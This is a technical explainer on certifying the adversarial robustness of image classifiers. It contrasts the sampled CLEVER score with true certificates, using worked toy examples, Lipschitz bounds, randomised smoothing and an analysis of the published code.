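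Most verifiers also compute their bounds in floating point, so their own rounding errors can make a certificate wrong. A verifier can guard against this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The PyRAT team describes its tool as sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 it limited this description to runs on CPUs, and PyRAT competed that year on a machine with a GPU. Rounding the bounds outward makes the certificate correct for the real-number network. To cover the deployed network too, the bounds must allow for every rounding error that the network itself can make, in whatever order the hardware performs the additions.

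Verifiers can also write out their proofs so that a much simpler program can check them. Several groups published methods for this in 2025 and 2026, and the organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require such proofs eventually. Independent checking would catch bugs like those SoundnessBench exposes. But a proof about real numbers still does not cover the rounding in the deployed network.

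## How an estimate differs from a certificate

A certificate means that no adversarial example lies within the stated radius, although a bug or a rounding error can make it wrong. A score such as CLEVER is easy to mistake for a certificate because it is also a distance, and often a similar one. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) notes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and nobody has proved whether the score lies above or below the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

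### Four numbers for the same input

The three-neuron network at x = 0 illustrates all four kinds of number. For the estimate, we draw ten random points between −1.5 and 1.5, find the steepest slope of the margin at those points, and divide the margin of 2 by that slope. We cap the result at 1.5 because we sampled no inputs further away.

| Kind of number | Source | Value | What a user can assert |
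|---|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bound | Intervals | 0.99 | No change of size 0.99 or less alters the answer |
| Exact distance | Solving each region | 1.25 | A change of size 1.25 alters the answer, and no smaller one does |
| Upper bound | An attack that searches only to the left | 2 | Some change of size 2 alters the answer |
| Estimate | Ten sampled slopes | 0.5 or 1.5 | This sample gave this number |

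The margin has slope 4 only beyond x = 1, which is a sixth of the sampled interval. If any of the ten points falls there, the estimate is 2/4 = 0.5. If none does, which happens about 16 per cent of the time, the steepest slope in the sample is 1 and the estimate is 2, capped at 1.5. The true distance is between 0.5 and 1.5, so whether the estimate is too low or too high depends on which points are sampled.

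*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports results for a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer. Averaged over 100 images, in the l-infinity norm, the best certified radius was 0.032, the CLEVER score 0.043, the exact distance 0.078 and the attack's distance 0.081. The average CLEVER score was below the average exact distance, but the scores for some individual images may have been too high. For the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, Weng and colleagues compared l2 scores with an attack that targeted the class the network ranked least likely. On 25 per cent of the images, the score was larger than the change the attack found, so it must have been larger than the true distance. When a score falls between a certified radius and an attack's distance, neither bound shows whether it is too high.

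### Why a sampled slope makes a model look more robust

If L is the margin's local Lipschitz constant over the ball of radius R around an input, then dividing the margin at that input by L gives a certified radius, capped at R. This works because L bounds the slope at every point in the ball, whereas a sample gives the slopes only at the points drawn.

The steepest slope in a sample can never exceed L, because every sampled point is in the ball. In *Beyond Lipschitz*, Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026) study a related measure based on how much a network's outputs differ between pairs of sampled points. They prove that it approaches the true value from below and that adding points never lowers it. For a network with a single linear layer, whose exact Lipschitz constant they could calculate, the sampled value was 1.11 and the exact value was 1.12.

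Dividing the margin by a slope that is too small always gives a radius larger than the slope bound, which can make the model look more robust than it is. The radius may still be safe, because the slope bound is cautious and assumes that the margin falls at its steepest rate all the way. For the three-neuron network with R = 1.5, the bound is 0.5 and the true distance is 1.25, so any slope estimate above 1.6 would still give a safe radius. A network's room for error is usually unknown, since measuring it requires the exact distance.

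CLEVER fits a statistical distribution to the sampled values and uses the upper end of that distribution rather than the steepest sampled slope. This upper end is at least as large as anything in the sample and may lie above or below L. The fit relies on an additional assumption from extreme value theory.

A robustness certificate needs an upper bound on a function's slope, but samples can prove only a lower bound. Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that, when a function can be measured only with noise, one can construct a lower limit on its Lipschitz constant that holds with a chosen confidence, but can't bound the constant from above without sampling every point. Donoho (1988) shows the same asymmetry in another statistical problem in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, where data can support the claim that a distribution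 has at least three peaks, but generally can't support an upper limit on the number of peaks.

Lower bounds on a slope can still catch errors. A sampled slope that exceeds a claimed upper bound refutes it, much as an adversarial example refutes a claimed certificate. Dölz and colleagues compared their sampled slopes with results from ECLipsE, a program that computes certified upper bounds on Lipschitz constants. For four networks trained on Californian house prices, they found that ECLipsE's value was below the true constant.

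### A dent that the sample misses

Suppose a sample from the interval between −1.5 and 1.5 happens to contain no point between 0.60 and 0.62. We can then subtract a narrow triangular dent from the margin of the three-neuron network, using three more ReLU units:

200 · [ReLU(x − 0.60) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.61) + ReLU(x − 0.62)]

This expression is 2 at x = 0.61 and zero everywhere outside the gap. The new margin at 0.61 is 2 − 0.61 − 2 = −0.61, so the answer changes there, and the minimum adversarial distortion drops from 1.25 to about 0.607. The steepest slope rises from 4 to 201.

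The original network and the dented one have the same margin and slope at every sampled point, so a method that uses only these numbers must return the same radius for both. A radius of 1 is correct for the original network but wrong for the dented one. We could also move the dent anywhere between the starting input and the nearest other sampled point, so the only radius that is safe for every network consistent with the sample is 0.

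Choosing the points more cleverly does not help. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) proposes non-uniform sampling for estimates of this kind, and other methods choose each new point based on earlier results. On the dented network, such a method would get the same results as before, so it would choose the same points and stop with the same answer. Optimisation has the same problem, since finding the steepest slope means maximising a function. Neumaier, in *My Views on Some Global Optimization Methods*, writes that methods with access only to function values and gradients "can never be sure of not having missed the global optimizer".

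The random points are drawn after the network is fixed, so nobody can place the dent in a gap between them, and the sample has some chance of hitting it. A hundred random points would miss this dent about half the time, while the 512,000 points that Weng and colleagues draw for each rival class would almost certainly hit it. But an image has many more dimensions than this example. In the l-infinity ball around an MNIST image, a region half as wide as the ball in each of the 784 pixels takes up 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or about 10⁻²³⁶, which is too small for any feasible number of random points to find.

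After 512,000 independent random draws, one can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that the slope exceeds the largest sampled value in at most about one part in 74,000 of the ball's volume. This holds for every network, but it does not limit how steep the slope is in the remaining part, and an attacker can search for the steep points there. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

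### What an assumption adds

A finite sample can certify robustness if we also know a limit on how much the margin can change between the sampled points. Suppose we know that the slope of the original three-neuron network's margin is never steeper than 4. The margin is 2 at x = 0, so the answer is safe up to 0.5 on either side. At x = 0.5 the margin is 1.5, so the answer is safe for another 0.375, up to 0.875. Repeating the step at 0.875 and 1.15625 covers every input from 0 up to, but not including, 1.25. Three more evaluations cover the same distances on the left, so seven evaluations certify every radius below the true distance of 1.25.

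Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz calculate how many evaluations it takes to find and certify a function's approximate maximum, given an upper bound on its slope. The number of input variables appears as an exponent in their formula, so the approach suits functions of a few variables much better than image classifiers. Sampling slopes does not provide the required upper bound, but Fast-Lip obtains one by analysing the network's weights.

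Other assumptions can replace a known slope. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove guarantees for slopes estimated from finite samples under mild conditions on the function. These guarantees apply only if the network meets those conditions. Dölz and colleagues also bound their sampling error, but calculating the bound requires knowing how much the function can vary between sampled points.

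### Randomised smoothing and 99.9 per cent confidence

Some certificates come from random samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen et al., 2019) describes randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier from an ordinary one, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many noisy copies of the input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input number, and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often for these copies.

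Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the leading class on a noisy copy of the input. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method counts predictions on random copies and computes a lower limit for p that holds with confidence 1 − α. If this limit is above ½, the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the l2 radius

σ · Φ⁻¹(lower limit for p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and a lower limit of 0.9, for example, Φ⁻¹ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

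This works for any base classifier because p is an average, whereas L is a maximum. A region too small for the sample to hit can contain the steepest slope in the ball, but it can contribute very little to an average. Adding noise also limits the slope of p without any assumption about the base classifier's slope. Moving the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only gradually, so p can change at a rate of at most about 0.4/σ, however steep the base classifier is.

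The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. In the dented three-neuron network with σ = 0.5, the dent changes the base classifier's answer on an interval 0.006 wide. At x = 0, p is still about 0.991, and the smoothed classifier is robust within a radius of about 1.19. With 100,000 noisy copies, the lower limit for p would typically certify a radius of about 1.17. The base classifier changes its answer inside that radius, at a distance of 0.607, so the certificate does not protect anyone who deploys it without the noise.

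According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, which leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate for each input. Among 50,000 images certified this way, up to 50 certificates could be false on average. This chance comes from the noise that the tester draws. When the lower limit for p is correct, the certificate covers every change within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses carefully. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

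The deployed smoothed classifier also has to draw samples, and it abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this by moving the input slightly less than the certified radius, to a point where the leading class has only just over half of the probability. The ideal smoothed classifier still gives the same answer there, but the sampled version often abstains.

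A result that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence can count as a certificate if there is a proof that its error rate holds for every network. CLEVER also relies on random samples, but it has no such error rate. It cannot have one without an assumption about the network, because for any fixed number of sample points, the dent described earlier can be made so small that the sample almost always misses it.

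*RRISE* is harder to classify. It trains a second network to predict the outcome of the noisy vote, which avoids most of the sampling, and then corrects the predictions using a set of calibration images. This type of correction, called conformal calibration, usually guarantees an error rate across inputs that resemble the calibration set. A user can then say how often certificates fail over many such images, but not that the certificate for a particular image has only a small chance of being false.

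### Certificates too small to be useful

A certificate can also be correct but nearly useless. A radius of 0, for example, is a valid lower bound for every network. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* reports an average certified radius of 0.00007 for an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, calculated by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. A certificate with this radius covers no 8-bit image except the original, because the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 56 times larger than the radius.

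On the same network, the best certificate averaged 0.024, CLEVER 0.072 and the attack 0.148. The exact distances could not feasibly be computed, but their average must lie between 0.024 and 0.148. That range is wide enough to make an estimate attractive, but one cannot tell from these figures whether 0.072 is too high. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe the same trade-off in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Methods like CLEVER scale well and often give tight estimates in practice, but provide no formal certificates, while methods with stronger guarantees take much more computation.

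### What "attack-agnostic" and "model-agnostic" mean

Weng and colleagues present CLEVER as the first attack-independent robustness measure that applies to any neural network classifier. Attack-independent means that computing the score does not involve running a particular attack. This avoids a bias that can arise when robustness is measured with a single attack. Developers often train networks on adversarial examples from one attack, and such a network may resist that attack but remain vulnerable to others. Testing it with the same attack would overstate its robustness.

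A score can be independent of every attack and still share a weakness with many of them. Most strong attacks follow gradients, and CLEVER samples gradients. If a network's gradients are uninformative, both can overestimate its robustness, which is the basis of Goodfellow's criticism. The term "attack-independent" describes how the score is computed and does not imply that the score is a lower bound for all attacks.

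CLEVER is model-agnostic, meaning that the same procedure works for classifiers of any architecture. Weng and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet, which have different building blocks, without deriving new bounds for each. Fast-Lin, by contrast, must bound every undecided ReLU between a pair of lines, and other kinds of unit need their own bounds. But because CLEVER samples the network instead of analysing its weights, it lacks the information about unsampled points that a certificate needs. Randomised smoothing is also model-agnostic, but it obtains its guarantee by changing the classifier.

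A model-agnostic method may still need access to the model's internals. CLEVER computes its gradients by back-propagation, which works backwards through the network's layers, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call it a white-box tool for network designers in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. The measure that Dölz and colleagues propose needs only inputs and outputs. Someone who could only query a model would have to approximate each of CLEVER's gradients by changing one input number at a time. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers, that takes 150,529 queries per sampled point, or about 77 billion for the 512,000 points used to compute one score against one rival class.

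## How CLEVER turns a margin and a slope into a score

CLEVER combines a theorem with a statistical estimate. The theorem uses the margin at an input and the steepest slope of the margin nearby to give a radius within which the network's answer cannot change. Computing that slope exactly is NP-hard, so CLEVER estimates it. The name stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. "Cross Lipschitz" refers to the slope of the difference between two class scores, and "extreme value" refers to the branch of statistics used for the estimate.

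### The margin divided by the slope

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the theorem for classifiers with smooth score functions. Weng and colleagues gave it a shorter proof and extended it to ReLU networks. Let g be the margin over one rival class, and let L be its local Lipschitz constant over the ball of radius R around the input x₀. Then no change smaller than

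min(g(x₀)/L, R)

makes the rival win or tie.

For the proof, take any change δ of size at most R. Both x₀ and x₀ + δ lie in the ball, so by the definition of L

|g(x₀ + δ) − g(x₀)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

The margin can therefore fall by at most L · ‖δ‖, which means that

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is less than g(x₀)/L, and as long as the margin is positive, the rival class scores below the original class. The radius is capped at R because L bounds the slopes only inside the ball. With several rivals, the smallest of their radii is safe against all of them.

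The proof by Hein and Andriushchenko is longer but shows where the bound loses precision. They add up the slopes of the margin along the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ. The resulting bound is the margin at x₀ divided by the average slope along the line. They then replace the average with the maximum over the ball, because nobody knows in advance which line leads to the nearest adversarial example. In the three-neuron network, the slope is 1 for the first four fifths of the way from 0 to 1.25 and 4 for the last fifth. The average is 1.6, so dividing the margin of 2 by it gives the true distance, 1.25. With the maximum slope of 4, the bound drops to 0.5.

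Measuring the slope of the difference between two scores, instead of adding their separate slopes, keeps L small. If f_c rises by 10 per unit of distance in some direction and f_j rises by 9, the margin rises by only 1, while the separate slopes add up to 19. Using a local constant also keeps L small. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The steepest of these transitions determines the global constant, however far it is from x₀. In their experiments, local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

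### Why the gradient needs a different norm

When input changes are measured in the l_p norm, Hölder's inequality bounds their effect using the gradient's l_q norm, the dual norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a small change δ, the margin g changes by approximately the sum of each input's gradient entry times the change to that input. By Hölder's inequality, this sum is at most ‖∇g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p. For every gradient, the two sides are equal in some direction, so a multiplier smaller than ‖∇g‖_q would not give a valid bound for all directions.

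In this example, the margin is 2 + 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the input is (0, 0). The gradient is (3, −4) everywhere, the same vector as in the earlier example.

| Norm of the change | Norm of the gradient | Slope | Margin / slope | A change of that size that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | l-infinity | 4 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| l2 | l2 | 5 | 0.4 | (−0.24, 0.32) |
| l-infinity | l1 | 7 | 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286) |

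In each row the bound equals the exact distance. This is true of every linear classifier because its slope is the same everywhere, so the maximum slope equals the average.

### Slopes at the kinks of a ReLU network

The original theorem requires gradients that vary continuously, and Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth approximation of the ReLU in their networks. Weng and colleagues handle the kinks of a real ReLU network by considering the margin along the straight line between two inputs, where it consists of finitely many straight pieces. On each piece, the margin changes by at most L times the length of the piece. The lengths add up to the distance between the inputs, so the inequality in the proof still holds. At the kinks, they replace the gradient with slopes taken in one direction at a time.

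Software can get the slope at a kink wrong. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which always equals x and so has slope 1. At x = 0, the library PyTorch computes a slope of 2 because it sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. By the same rule, the three-neuron network would have slope 0 at its starting input, although the margin falls at a rate of 1 on both sides. This error matters little for CLEVER because a point drawn at random from the ball has probability zero of landing on a kink.

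### A certificate when the slope is known

The theorem gives a certificate if L is the true local Lipschitz constant or any upper bound on it. Fast-Lip, described earlier, works this way. So do networks designed with a fixed limit on their slope, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews. In the most common design, every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. This limit applies to the whole list of class scores, while the margin is the difference between two of them. In the l2 norm, that difference can change up to √2 times as fast as the list, so a margin of 2 certifies a radius of 2/√2, or about 1.41. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network.

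*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a variant that calculates a separate slope bound for each rival class from the layers' weights. For a long time, the main criticism of these methods was that they performed poorly on large datasets such as ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to networks with billions of parameters and improved on earlier ImageNet results by 8 per cent at radius 1.

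For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the Lipschitz constant L, and the product of the layers' constants is usually too large to give a useful certificate. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a better formula for networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, their method would have to consider almost every path through the network separately, so the computation grows quickly. Weng and colleagues wanted a number for networks like Inception-v3, so they estimated L from samples instead of computing an upper bound.

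### Estimating the steepest slope

The simplest estimate is the steepest slope in a random sample. Weng and colleagues reject it because a good estimate might need a very large sample, and because the sample maximum alone does not show how far it is from the true maximum. They use extreme value theory instead, which describes how the largest of many random draws is distributed. Under certain conditions, this distribution approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. The slopes in the ball cannot exceed L, so they choose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end. Its formula for the probability that the largest draw is at most y is

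exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 for y at or above a.

The number a is the upper end of the curve, also called the right end-point, and CLEVER uses it as the estimate of L. The number b sets how widely the maxima spread below a, and c sets the shape of the curve.

Suppose a = 4, b = 1 and c = 2. Then about 37 per cent of the maxima are below 3, 78 per cent are below 3.5 and 99 per cent are below 3.9. We would expect only one of 100 maxima to be above 3.9, but a good fit can still estimate the upper end as near 4 from how the other 99 thin out towards it.

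CLEVER fits a, b and c by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed maxima most probable. The fit needs many maxima, so CLEVER draws N_b batches of N_s points each and keeps one maximum from each batch.

For one chosen rival class j, the procedure is as follows. The result is the targeted CLEVER score.

1. Run the network on x₀ and compute the margin g(x₀) over class j.
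2. Draw N_s random points, uniformly and independently, from the ball of radius R around x₀.
3. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin by back-propagation and take its l_q norm.
4. Keep the largest of these N_s norms.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N_b maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, and take its right end-point â as the slope.
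7. Return g(x₀)/â or R, whichever is smaller.

The untargeted score covers every way in which the answer could change:

1. Compute the targeted score for each of the K − 1 rival classes.
2. Return the smallest.

Step 6 is the only reason the targeted score is not a certificate. If â were certain to be at least L, the score would be a certified radius.

Multiplying all class scores by the same constant does not affect CLEVER, because the margin and the slope grow by the same factor. But converting the scores to probabilities changes CLEVER even though the classifier's answers stay the same. With softmax, the usual conversion, the three-neuron network's margin at x = 0 becomes 0.76 and its steepest slope within distance 2 becomes 2, so the bound is 0.38, compared with 0.5 for the raw scores. Both bounds are valid, but comparing two models requires using the same kind of output for both. Weng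 and Zhang (2017) use the raw scores in their sampling script, *estimate_gradient_norm.py*, because the gradients are usually larger and more stable.

The project's code page, *CLEVER*, by the GitHub user huanzhang12, has a worked example for an ImageNet photograph of a bustard, a large ground-dwelling bird. The example uses a ResNet-50 classifier and 100 batches of 512 points. The last column gives the size of the change that a strong attack found for the same rival class.

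| Rival class | How it was chosen | l2 CLEVER score | Attack's l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan | Second most probable class | 0.132 | 0.160 |
| Pay-phone | At random | 0.612 | 0.820 |
| Chickadee | Least probable class | 0.644 | 0.853 |

For this photograph, the scores rank the three rivals in the same order as the attack's distances do, and are 17 to 25 per cent smaller than those distances. With pixel values spanning a range of 1, the l-infinity score for the ptarmigan is 0.00062, about a sixth of the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel.

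### The score of the three-neuron network

For the three-neuron network at x = 0, the margin is 2. With R = 2, the true L is 4, so the valid bound is 2/4 = 0.5. With R = 1, the true L is 1, so the margin divided by the slope is 2, and the cap at R reduces the bound to 1. Both bounds are below the true distance of 1.25.

The earlier estimate from ten sampled slopes used R = 1.5. With R = 2, the steep part is a quarter of the interval, so all ten points fall outside it with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6 per cent. In that case the score is 2, which is 60 per cent above the true distance, and capping the score at R does not lower it because R is also 2.

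Weng and colleagues used batches of 1,024 points. At that size, the chance of a batch missing the steep part is about 10⁻¹²⁸, so every batch would have a maximum of exactly 4. The maxima would have no spread to fit a curve to, but 4 would be the right answer.

### Choosing the sampling radius

In the three-neuron network, the valid bound first rises with R and then falls:

| R | True L | Margin / L | Bound after the cap |
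|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When R is small, the cap determines the result. As R grows, the ball includes steep places that are too far away to matter, which raises L and lowers the bound. The theorem holds for every R, so Hein and Andriushchenko take the largest bound, which is 1 here and occurs where the two effects balance.

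This is safe only if we know L for each radius. With estimated slopes, picking the largest of several scores favours samples that missed a steep part of the function. If the ten points at R = 2 all missed the steep part, we would choose the score of 2 over the correct value of 1. Each additional radius also requires a new sample.

Because the score is capped at R, it can't exceed the true distance when R is smaller than that distance, however bad the sample is. At R = 1.1, less than 5 per cent of the interval is steep, and ten sampled points usually miss the steep part entirely. The score is then 1.1, which is well above the valid bound of 0.5 but still below the true distance of 1.25. However, choosing such an R on purpose requires already knowing a safe radius.

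A cap that is too low also hides differences between models. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with an older estimate by Wood and Zhang, which measures slopes between pairs of sampled points. With the least likely class as the target, the older method gave an average l2 radius of 8.0 for one MNIST network and 52.1 for another, but a cap of R = 5 would reduce both to 5.

Most of the scores reported in the CLEVER paper were far below the cap. For a convolutional CIFAR network and randomly chosen rival classes, the average l2 score was 0.146, so the radius of the sampled ball was 34 times the average radius it was used to estimate.

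A ball this wide has another drawback in high dimensions, because almost all of its volume is close to its surface. Half the points drawn uniformly from an l2 ball of radius 5 around an MNIST image are more than 4.995 away from the image. The probability that a given point lies within distance 1 of the image is 5⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Uniform sampling therefore measures slopes near the surface and practically never tests the region around the image that the score estimates to be safe. If the margin is steeper there than near the surface, the sample will miss those steeper slopes.

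### What the released code does differently

For the l2 norm, the sampling script that Weng and Zhang released, *estimate_gradient_norm.py*, takes random points at a distance of about 1 from the image and multiplies each displacement by a random factor between 0 and 3. The distances are then spread roughly evenly from 0 to 3, so many more points lie close to the image than if the script drew uniformly from a ball of radius 5.

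The script also clips each point to the valid pixel range. In an MNIST image, most pixels are completely black or white, and about half of the random changes would push them out of range. Clipping cancels these changes and shrinks a distance of 3 to about 2.1. Leaving out invalid images is consistent with the theorem, since Hein and Andriushchenko allow L to be the steepest slope over only the valid inputs in the ball. But the clipped points are not a uniform sample of those inputs.

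A second script, *clever.py* (Weng and Zhang, 2017), performs the fit. Weng and Zhang found that the standard optimiser sometimes diverged to very large values of a, b and c, so they added a small penalty on the shape c. They also found that the optimiser could settle on a bad fit if it started too far from the right shape, so the script starts from seven different shapes and keeps the fit that agrees best with the observed maxima in a statistical test. If even the best fit agrees very poorly, the script uses the steepest sampled slope instead.

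The second script does not cap the score at the sampling radius R. This makes no difference when the score is well below R, but otherwise the score can be wrong even if the slope is exact. For the three-neuron network with R = 1, the slope is 1 and the uncapped score is 2, although the network's answer changes at a distance of 1.25.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used software library, has its own version of CLEVER. This version does apply the cap, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains that the estimated slope might not apply to larger changes. According to the library's *art.metrics* documentation, users have to choose the norm, radius, batch size and number of batches, which have no default values.

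The library draws all its batches from one pool, which by default is ten times the size of a batch. With 1,024 points per batch, the pool has 10,240 points, whereas the published method uses 512,000 separate points. About one batch in ten would contain the steepest point in the pool, so around 50 of the 500 maxima would be identical. The published method assumes that the batches are independent.

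Two people can therefore report different quantities as "the CLEVER score" of the same network. A comparison between models is fair only if the same program computed all the scores with the same settings.

### How much computation a score takes

Weng and colleagues used N_b = 500, N_s = 1,024 and R = 5 in all their experiments, which requires 512,000 gradients for each targeted score. They timed a single batch on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. The times in the other columns are this time multiplied by the number of batches.

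| Network | One batch | 500 batches | 50 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 24 min | 2.4 min |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 42 min | 4.2 min |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 74 min | 7.4 min |

These times are for one image and one rival class. The ImageNet experiments used 100 images with three rival classes each, which would take about 15 days for Inception-v3 on one such card. Newer hardware is faster, but the number of gradients stays the same. If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, a single run per image gives a certificate.

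The untargeted score is the smallest of the targeted scores, so computing it multiplies the time by the number of rival classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so one untargeted score for Inception-v3 would take about 51 days at the published settings. huanzhang12 recommends using the targeted score for the second most probable class, since that is usually one of the easiest classes to reach. If another class is easier to reach, this substitute is higher than the untargeted score, apart from sampling error, and makes the network look more robust.

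Using 50 batches also cuts the time for Inception-v3 from 15 days to about 37 hours. Weng and colleagues recomputed their l2 scores with 50, 100 and 250 batches and found that 50 or 100 were usually enough for reasonable accuracy. The exception was an MNIST network whose score kept changing as they added batches. It used bounded ReLUs, which cut off large values as well as negative ones.

The CLEVER paper suggests starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stops changing much. This checks whether the sample is large enough for a stable fit, but not whether the slope is right. If a steep region is too small for 50 batches to hit, 500 will usually miss it too, and the score will look stable anyway.

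## Whether the extreme value argument holds

CLEVER fits a curve to the batch maxima and uses the curve's upper end as its estimate of L. A theorem about the largest of many random draws gives reason to expect this estimate to be close to L, but a neural network may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### The theorem and its three limits

Let F(y) be the probability that one random draw is at most y. The largest of n independent draws is then at most y with probability F(y)ⁿ. This distribution moves upward and changes width as n grows, so one has to shift and rescale it to see a stable shape. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns numbers aₙ > 0 and bₙ for which

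F(aₙ·y + bₙ)ⁿ

approaches some distribution G as n grows. If such numbers exist, and G is not concentrated on a single point, then G belongs to one of three families.

| Family | Upper end | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | none | heavy tails, where extremely large values are fairly common |
| Gumbel | none | light tails, such as that of the normal distribution |
| Reverse Weibull | finite | quantities with an upper limit, such as a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 |

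The central limit theorem guarantees a limiting distribution for averages whenever the variance is finite, whereas the corresponding theorem on maxima only describes the limit if one exists. Weng and colleagues include this condition in their formal statement, but in the text they write that the theory "ensures" that maxima follow one of the three families.

CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family because no slope in the ball exceeds L. That upper bound rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family. The limit depends on how quickly slopes become rare just below L. If the share of the ball with slopes within t of L shrinks like a power tᶜ as t approaches 0, the maxima have a reverse Weibull limit with shape c. If it shrinks much faster, like e^(−1/t), the limit is Gumbel, which has no upper endpoint to use as an estimate of L.

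### Slopes that take finitely many values

For ReLU networks there may be no limit of any of the three kinds, and the proof is in the CLEVER paper's own appendix. Theorem D.1 considers a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of U ReLU units. The units divide the input space into at most

C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U units. With two inputs and three units, that makes seven. The gradient is the same everywhere in a region, so the slope takes at most as many values as there are regions. The theorem's statement calls F "piece-wise linear", but the proof correctly derives that it is piecewise constant, rising only in jumps.

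The same holds for ReLU networks of any depth, because they too have one gradient per region. It does not hold for the paper's two softplus networks, because softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU and their gradients vary continuously.

Suppose the regions with the steepest slope, L, fill a share p of the ball. A batch of n points misses them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. In the limit every batch maximum is exactly L, so shifting or rescaling the maxima cannot give them a Weibull distribution. *Limit theorems for pseudo sum of discrete distributions* (2023) proves that maxima settle on one value in this way exactly when that value is the largest possible and has positive probability. *Finiteness of Record values and Alternative Asymptotic Theory of Records* (2019) gives the corresponding result for a running maximum, which sets only finitely many new records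 under the same condition.

This failure is harmless if p is large, as in the three-neuron network, where practically every batch includes the true L and no fit is needed. The fit matters only when the steepest regions are so small that most batches miss them, and then the sample is still far from the limit the theorem describes.

The fit is defensible as an approximation. A hidden layer of 100 units can produce 2¹⁰⁰ regions if the network has at least 100 inputs. These regions can each have a different slope, and that many slopes may be almost as good as a continuous range. People's heights in whole millimetres also take finitely many values, and a normal curve still describes them well.

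A curve can fit the sampled maxima well and still end at the wrong value. Suppose the slopes in a ball are spread evenly over four million values between 0 and 4, except in a region with a billionth of the volume, where the slope is 40. The maxima of batches of 1,024 points will closely follow a reverse Weibull curve that ends at 4. The chance that any of the 512,000 points in 500 batches lands in the steep region is about 0.05 per cent, so the estimate of the maximum slope, L, will almost always be about a tenth of the true value. The approximation works only if the unsampled slopes continue the pattern of the sampled ones.

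### How much of the ball the sample reaches

In high dimensions, random points miss most of the ball in a systematic way. Take an l2 ball in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR image, and a plane at a distance of one tenth of the radius from the centre. The part of the ball beyond the plane holds at most

exp(−3,072 × 0.1² / 2) = exp(−15.36)

of the volume, or about 2 parts in 10 million. On average, at most 0.11 of CLEVER's 512,000 points would land there. This is a generous bound. An exact formula from Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo fail to work properly in high-dimensional optimization problems?*, gives about 1.4 parts in 100 million, or 0.007 points. For an ImageNet photograph, the bound on the volume is below 10⁻³²⁶.

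The same bound, exp(−15.36), applies in the l-infinity ball to the share of points whose pixels have moved towards a given corner by an average of at least a tenth of the radius.

Suppose the slope at each point in an l2 ball of radius R is 1 + x₁/R, where x₁ is the change to the first input. The slope is 1 at the centre and reaches its maximum, L = 2, at one point on the edge. In 3,072 dimensions, the steepest of 512,000 sampled slopes would typically be about 1.09, so CLEVER's fitted curve would have to extrapolate from there to 2.

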